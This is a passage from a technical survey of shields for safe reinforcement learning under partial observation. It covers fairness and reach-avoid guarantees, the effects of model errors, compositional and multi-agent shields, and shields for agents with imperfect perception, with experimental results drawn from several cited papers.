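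An agent could alternate between a and b, starting with a. If the initial state is x₀, a moves it to x₁ and b moves it back, so the agent never plays a in x₁. The support is always {x₀, x₁}, and the agent takes both actions there infinitely often, so it counts as fair, but it misses the target with probability 1/2.

A slightly stronger condition closes the gap: at every step, whatever has happened so far, the agent must take each allowed action with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. The earlier argument for choosing uniformly among the kept actions then carries over. If the region has m pairs of state and support, and β is the smallest positive transition probability, then

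P(no target within k · m steps) ≤ (1 − (εβ)ᵐ)ᵏ,

which tends to 0 as k grows. The bound holds for agents with unlimited memory, including learners that change their behavior as they go.

Junges and colleagues say that most reinforcement-learning strategies are fair because they randomize over all actions. That is enough if the probabilities stay above a fixed minimum, but many learners explore less over time. Suppose that an agent in version A has learned that the hazard is on the left, and opens the right door with probability 1/2 on the next step, 1/4 on the one after, then 1/8 and so on. It takes each allowed action with positive probability at every step, but the probability that it never opens the door is

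∏ₙ (1 − 1/2ⁿ) ≈ 29%.

The theorem sets no limit on how long the agent takes. In version A, the agent needs 110 steps on average if, once it knows the side, it opens the correct door with a probability of only 1% per step. It needs 12 if it chooses uniformly. Carr and colleagues note that shields can also enforce a deadline, which gives a guarantee within a finite number of steps. In version A, no deadline works from {L, R}, because every listen before the deadline may fail. From {L}, a deadline of one step is enough, and the shield then allows only opening the right door.

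The same argument applies to almost-sure Büchi objectives. If every pair in the region has a path of allowed actions to a target, and the process continues after each visit, then an agent that chooses each allowed action with at least some fixed positive probability visits targets infinitely often with probability 1.

### Why version B allows only listening

In version B, where every hint may be wrong, a safety shield allows only listening at {L, R}. Hints never change the support, so the shield never allows any other action. Even with a lead of ten hints, opening the indicated door would be a mistake with probability about 3 · 10⁻⁸, and almost-sure winning requires that probability to be zero. For the reach-avoid objective, {L, R} is outside the winning region, so there is no shield to build.

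A shield could instead allow a small risk, say 1%. In version B, the agent could then open a door at a lead of three hints, where the risk is 0.55%. Such a shield has to track the exact belief, so it needs the exact probabilities as well as the possible transitions.

Heck and colleagues prove that, even when the agent sees the state, for any risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1 there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both guarantee the threshold and permit every strategy that meets it. In their example, with a threshold of 1/2, a coin flip leads to one of two states, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A strategy that takes the fatal action in only one of these states fails with probability 1/2, which meets the threshold. To permit every such strategy, a shield must allow the fatal action in both states, but then it also permits the strategy that takes it in both and fails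 with probability 1.

When the agent proposes the fatal action in the first state, the shield cannot determine which of these strategies the agent is following, because it observes only one run and not what the agent would have done in the other state. A shield that permits the action in both states is unsafe, but blocking it in either state rules out an acceptable strategy. Two safe shields with a positive threshold therefore cannot always be merged, unlike two winning regions for almost-sure safety.

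Heck and colleagues describe two compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all runs that did not occur. In the example, it permits both fatal actions, so the agent may fail with probability 1. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those runs and blocks both actions.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also assumes full observation, avoids the problem by adding a safety level to the state. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a safety level for each possible next state. In the coin-flip example, it would have to decide before the flip in which state it may take the risk.

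Under partial observation, computing an exact shield for a risk threshold would require deciding whether some strategy keeps the risk from the current belief below the threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues list this question as undecidable even for safety objectives. For safety, an algorithm can still approximate the lowest achievable risk, so a shield could use upper bounds on that risk, though it might block some actions unnecessarily. For reachability, no algorithm can approximate the best probability of success in every POMDP, so there is no general way to tell how overcautious such a shield is.

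### Objectives that a table of supports cannot express

For coBüchi objectives, which require the agent to visit bad states only finitely often, an algorithm can find a finite-memory strategy that wins almost surely whenever one exists. Turning that strategy into a shield is harder. In the earlier six-state example, the agent wins by alternating between actions a and b while its support never changes. A table from supports to actions has only three options:

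- If it allows only a, or only b, the agent keeps returning to bad states.
- If it allows both, the agent can alternate, but nothing makes it do so.

Here, a fair agent, meaning one that takes each action with at least a fixed positive probability at every step, visits bad states infinitely often with probability 1.

A shield with more memory can solve this. The decision algorithm for finite memory already uses labels that record which states are settled, meaning that the process will stay among good states from then on. A shield can use a table that maps each label to its allowed actions, with the agent choosing its next label as well as its action. This works like a reach-avoid shield whose targets are the settled states. In the six-state example, the table allows both actions until a state is settled, then forces the agent to alternate between them. The minimum-probability condition now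 helps again, because it makes the agent eventually reach a settled state.

Such a shield may leave out starting points from which the agent could win with infinite memory. No algorithm can find the largest region that includes them, because it would then decide almost-sure coBüchi, which is undecidable. This limitation does not apply to the revealing models of Belly and colleagues, where an agent that can win a coBüchi objective almost surely can do so with a strategy that depends only on the support. A table with one action per support is therefore enough.

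### What the designer must know

The shield depends only on which transitions are possible. In version A, the table stays the same if each listen reveals the side with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, although the agent then needs 1,000 listens on average instead of 10. Errors about which transitions exist matter much more:

| Error in the model | Safety shield | Reach-avoid shield |
|---|---|---|
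| Wrong probabilities, but all positive | Still safe | Still works for fair agents |
| Extra transitions | Still safe, may block more | May never reach the target |
| Missing transitions | May fail | May fail |

Carr and colleagues prove the positive entries. An extra transition can only add states to the tracked support, so it still contains the true state. The model also includes every observation that can really occur. The tracked support therefore stays in the region, and the agent avoids bad states. However, the shield may be very restrictive. If the model of version A wrongly includes a chance that the safe door leads to Bad, the shield never lets the agent open any door.

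For reachability, an extra transition in the model may create a path that does not exist in the real system. Suppose listening never reveals anything, but the designer uses the model of version A, in which it sometimes does. {L, R} is then classified as winning, and the shield allows only listening there. The agent never visits Bad, but it also never reaches Exit, even if it is fair.

A transition missing from the model can break both guarantees. Suppose each listen reports the correct side with probability 0.1 and the wrong side with probability 0.001, but the designer's model leaves out the wrong reports. After a false "left" report, the tracked support is {L} although the hazard is on the right, and the shield allows the agent to open the right door. An agent that acts on the first report ends up in Bad about 1% of the time.

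The formal definition in the 2022 paper correctly requires the model to contain every real transition, but the sentence introducing the safety theorem states the reverse. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reverses the implication in the definition itself, although the explanation next to it is correct. If safety is the only concern, a designer who is unsure whether a transition is possible should include it. A reach-avoid guarantee requires the exact set of transitions.

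The run-time loop can sometimes detect a missing transition. If the agent keeps listening after the false "left" and then hears "right", that observation is impossible from {L} under the model, so the tracked support becomes empty. An empty support proves that the model is wrong, but by then the agent may already have acted on the error.

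## Shields in experiments and the limits of their guarantee

A safety shield keeps any agent safe if the model includes every possible transition. Experiments aren't needed to establish this, but they can show whether an agent still learns well with a shield, how large a model can get, and what happens when observations give too little information for the shield to allow anything useful.

### Learning with and without a shield

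In their 2022 paper, Carr and colleagues tested shields on the six kinds of grid problem from the solver comparison, using instances with 37 to 5,976 states. They combined the shields with five deep reinforcement learning methods: DQN, DDQN, PPO, REINFORCE and a version of SAC. Some agents received the current belief support as an extra input to their neural network.

The table gives the number of safety violations for REINFORCE, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and an episode ends at the first violation.

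| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros are what the theorem predicts, because the shield and the simulated environment used the same model.

In the last two rows, the agent trained behind the shield for 1,000 episodes before the shield was removed or began to fade. After a sudden removal, the agent broke the safety requirement in 47% of the remaining episodes, versus 63% for an agent that never had a shield. An agent that could never take a forbidden action has not experienced its consequences. When the shield faded, its probability of acting fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent met a few penalties while it was still mostly protected. This reduced violations after training a hundredfold compared with sudden removal, but the shield's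 guarantee no longer held.

Shields also sped up learning, because shielded agents found rewards more often. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random hits a trap after about 12 steps. With a shield, it can't hit a trap and reaches the exit after about 47 steps. In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner, for a reward of about −100, when 991 was possible. An earlier draft, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, reported that shielded agents needed an order of magnitude fewer training episodes. The abstract of the later version says only that a shield can improve the speed of learning.

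Giving an agent the belief support helped less than shielding it. In Obstacle, a shielded agent that received only the plain observations did far better than an unshielded one that received the observations, the support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed. One DQN agent there received the support as input but still rated a dangerous move highest. When the support included two columns, it valued moving south at 784, more than any other move. When the support contained only the column with the trap, it valued the same move at −456. The agent's values balanced a likely gain against a possible crash, whereas a shield blocks any move that is dangerous in even one possible state.

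Two of the problems show where a shield contributes little or even lowers the reward:

- In Evade, the shield rarely blocked anything, and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway. An agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.
- In Refuel, an unshielded agent did better if episodes were very short. It could reach the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while the shield made it turn back to recharge.

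### Splitting a large model into parts

Building a shield for a whole model soon requires too much computation. Carr and colleagues (2025) split the states into overlapping or separate parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a shield for each part. Each part also includes the states just across its border that are reachable in one step. These border states are absorbing in that part's model because another part covers what happens there.

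At run time, a program tracks the full belief support and passes to each part the states that belong to it. The agent may take an action only if every part allows it. The combination is safe if two conditions hold:

- Every state belongs to at least one part.
- Every possible starting state is also a starting state of its part.

Suppose the agent takes only actions that all parts allow. At each step, some part contains the true state and all its successors, and that part would have blocked the action if any successor were bad. By induction, the agent never reaches a bad state.

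Despite this argument, the agent can still run out of allowed actions. Suppose a visible hall leads to a version of the two-door problem in which the agent cannot listen. The agent can stay in the hall or enter, and entering leads to L or R. The model is split into two parts, one containing the hall and L, and the other containing R. The first part's shield allows entering, because L has a safe move and the shield treats R as a place where nothing more happens. Once the agent has entered, the first shield allows only the right door and the second allows only the left, so the agent has no allowed action. A shield for the whole model would have kept the agent in the hall.

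The times below are in seconds, with a limit of 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours:

| Problem | States in the whole model | States in a part | Time, whole model | Time, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 10 × 10 | 101 | 50 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle 20 × 20 | 401 | 145 | timeout | 1,605 |
| Refuel 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 651 | 816 | 150 |
| Refuel 16 × 16 | 4,609 | 1,235 | timeout | 860 |
| Evade 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 2,501 | 1,510 | 213 |
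| Evade 10 × 10 | 16,391 | 7,121 | timeout | 1,609 |
| Intercept 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 4,705 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept 16 × 16 | 49,235 | 10,032 | timeout | 4,601 |

The paper claims to provide shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the state counts it lists support a factor of about five. It doesn't list the total for the largest Evade grid, whose parts have 14,501 states.

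Agents with combined shields had no violations, and 95% of their runs succeeded after training, the same as with a single shield. During training, 75% of their runs succeeded, compared with 90% with a single shield. The violation counts for the other settings are probably not new measurements, because they are identical to those from 2022 even though the new study covers four kinds of problem instead of six. Carr and colleagues chose all the splits by hand and suggest that a program could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them.

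### Shields inside a planner

A planner with a model can use a shield without any training. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* adds shields to POMCP, which represents the belief by a collection of sampled states and picks each action by simulating thousands of possible futures.

The paper also splits large models, but it works backward from the goal. A border state becomes a local target only after the method finds it in the neighboring part's winning region. This prevents a handover to a part that has no way to continue, but the method may miss some winning supports. In one example, a robot near a doorway can reach the goal only by first stepping back into the previous room. Each room's region would have to be computed after the other's, so the method adds neither.

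There are two ways to apply the shield. The planner can remove forbidden actions only from its next choice, or it can remove them throughout the simulated futures. The table shows results for split models, averaged over ten runs:

| Problem | States | Return, no shield | Unsafe visits, no shield | Return, next choice only | Return, all simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 9 × 9 | 82 | 974 | 1.9 | 939 | 964 |
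| Refuel 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199 | 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 1,013 | 0.5 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1,008 | 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

The shielded planners never visited an unsafe state. Shielding only the next choice often gave poor returns, because the planner's estimates of an action's value were based on later moves that the shield would then forbid. On the largest problem, even the better method got about half the return of the unshielded planner and took 1.4 seconds per step instead of 0.87. Computing one region for the whole model exceeded the one-hour limit on the last three problems in the table.

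The sampled belief weakens the guarantee. If a state has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a set of 10,000 independent samples misses it about 90% of the time, and the shield then checks a support that omits it. The paper notes this risk and relies on a large enough sample. Tracking the exact support alongside the samples would remove the risk.

### Several agents with separate observations

When several agents act at once without communicating, whether one agent's move is safe depends on what the others do. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a free cell, and either may enter it, but not both. Since neither knows what the other will choose, their shields have to make one of them wait.

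*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) computes such shields from a description of safe team behavior. The method first finds the safe joint actions, then chooses a set of actions for each agent so that every combination of the agents' choices is safe. Each agent's shield tracks all the situations that fit that agent's observations and allows only actions acceptable in all of them.

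They tested the shields on robots that move at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. Without shields, robots collided in 73% of runs with two robots and 97% with three. With shields there were no collisions, but some runs ended because a shield had no safe action to offer:

| Robots | How far each sees, in cells | Runs with no safe action | Runs in which all reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
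| 2 | 2 | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 41% | 26% |

A stricter shield never ran out of actions, mostly because it kept the robots in place. Only about 5% of runs with two robots reached the targets.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two other approaches. Melcer and colleagues compute one shield for the whole team and split it into local ones. Brorholt and colleagues order the agents and let each one rely only on guarantees from earlier agents, so their method cannot handle two agents that depend on each other.

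### Sensors that can always be wrong

A shield works with a finite set of observations, so something must first translate a camera image or a passage of text into one of them. A neural network that does this sometimes makes mistakes. When almost any mistake is possible in almost any state, observations rule out few states and supports stay large, as in version B of the door example.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested the support-based shield under these conditions. In their TaxiNet problem, an aircraft follows the center line of a taxiway using a network's estimates of its position and heading. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole. They also used versions of Obstacle and Refuel with noisier or less informative observations. They made Refuel harder because a trained agent could solve the original almost perfectly without a shield.

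A run was "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. The results for the support-based shield over 200 runs were:

| Problem | States | Observations | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 1.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | – | – | – |

For Refuel, there were too many reachable supports to compute the shield. In TaxiNet, no support was winning, because the states that remain possible require conflicting corrections. TaxiNet and CartPole each have as many observations as states, but TaxiNet's observations are far less reliable, so the number of observations does not show how informative they are.

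A correct support-based shield never allows a failure from a winning support. The failures may have occurred because Scarbro and Mangal built this shield from estimated error rates. A mistake that never occurred in the data has an estimated rate of 0, but the simulation could still produce it. The shield's model would then lack a possible transition, which can break the safety guarantee.

### Accepting some risk

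Scarbro and Mangal propose using probabilities again. They start with a shield for an agent that sees the true state. Their new shield allows an action if, under the agent's belief, the probability that the first shield would allow it is at least β, for example 0.95.

The simplest version of the shield tracks one belief, using the estimated error rates. A more careful version replaces each rate with a confidence interval. For example, if 100 labeled images of one position contain no misreadings of a certain kind, the 95% interval for that kind's rate runs from 0 to 3.6%. The shield tracks a set that contains every belief consistent with the intervals, and it allows an action only if it passes the test for every belief in the set.

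In version B of the door example, suppose the accuracy of a hint is known only to lie between 0.8 and 0.9. After three hints of "left" in a row, the belief in L could be as low as 64/65, or 98.5%. A shield with β = 0.99 therefore requires a fourth hint of "left", which raises the lower bound to 99.6%. With a known accuracy of 0.85, three hints would have been enough.

Here are the results at the thresholds with the fewest failures:

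| Problem | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | One belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | One belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacle | Set of beliefs | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Refuel | One belief | 0% | 84% | 16% |

Both versions let many more runs finish than the support-based shield did, but they also allowed more failures. The careful version took 83 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet, compared with about 9 microseconds for a single belief, and was too slow for CartPole and Refuel. On Refuel, a shield that used only the latest observation and a threshold of 0.5 completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%. A stricter shield can therefore restrict an agent much more for a small gain in safety.

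The formal guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, H. If the intervals contain the true error rates, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is a lower bound on the probability that an action allowed by the first shield keeps a safe agent safe for one step. In these experiments γ was 1, so for β = 0.95 and 20 steps the bound is 36%, while 66% of the TaxiNet runs avoided failure. For 100 steps, the bound is 0.6%.

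In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues avoid modeling sensor errors. They note that a system like the taxiing aircraft often fails with probability 1 if it runs forever, so they too aim for safety over a limited time. They use conformal prediction to turn each image into a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows the actions that are acceptable in every state of the set.

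That percentage holds only if the agent's images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A shielded agent steers toward some positions and away from others, which changes the distribution. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for this case to future work. They prove a bound for an agent that always sees the true state and never gets stuck. If the shield limits the risk of each action to λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96%.

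Scarbro and Mangal later compared the two approaches on simulated taxiway images. With sets that contain the true state 99.5% of the time, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The shield with a set of beliefs failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%. This shield can combine evidence from several images, while the conformal shield uses only the latest one.

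Both approaches still need an exact model of how actions change the state. For CartPole, Scarbro and Mangal divided position, speed, angle and angular speed into three ranges each, which gives 81 states plus one for failure. The guarantee applies to this finite model. Extending it to a real cart would require bounding the error that the division introduces, which they leave open.

Scarbro and colleagues suggest that an agent that gets stuck should stop or hand control to a person. This works only if stopping is safe. If stopping is always safe, the designer can add it to the model as an action, and every support without a bad state becomes winning for safety. The shield can then always allow an action, but that action may be to stop, in which case the agent never reaches the goal.
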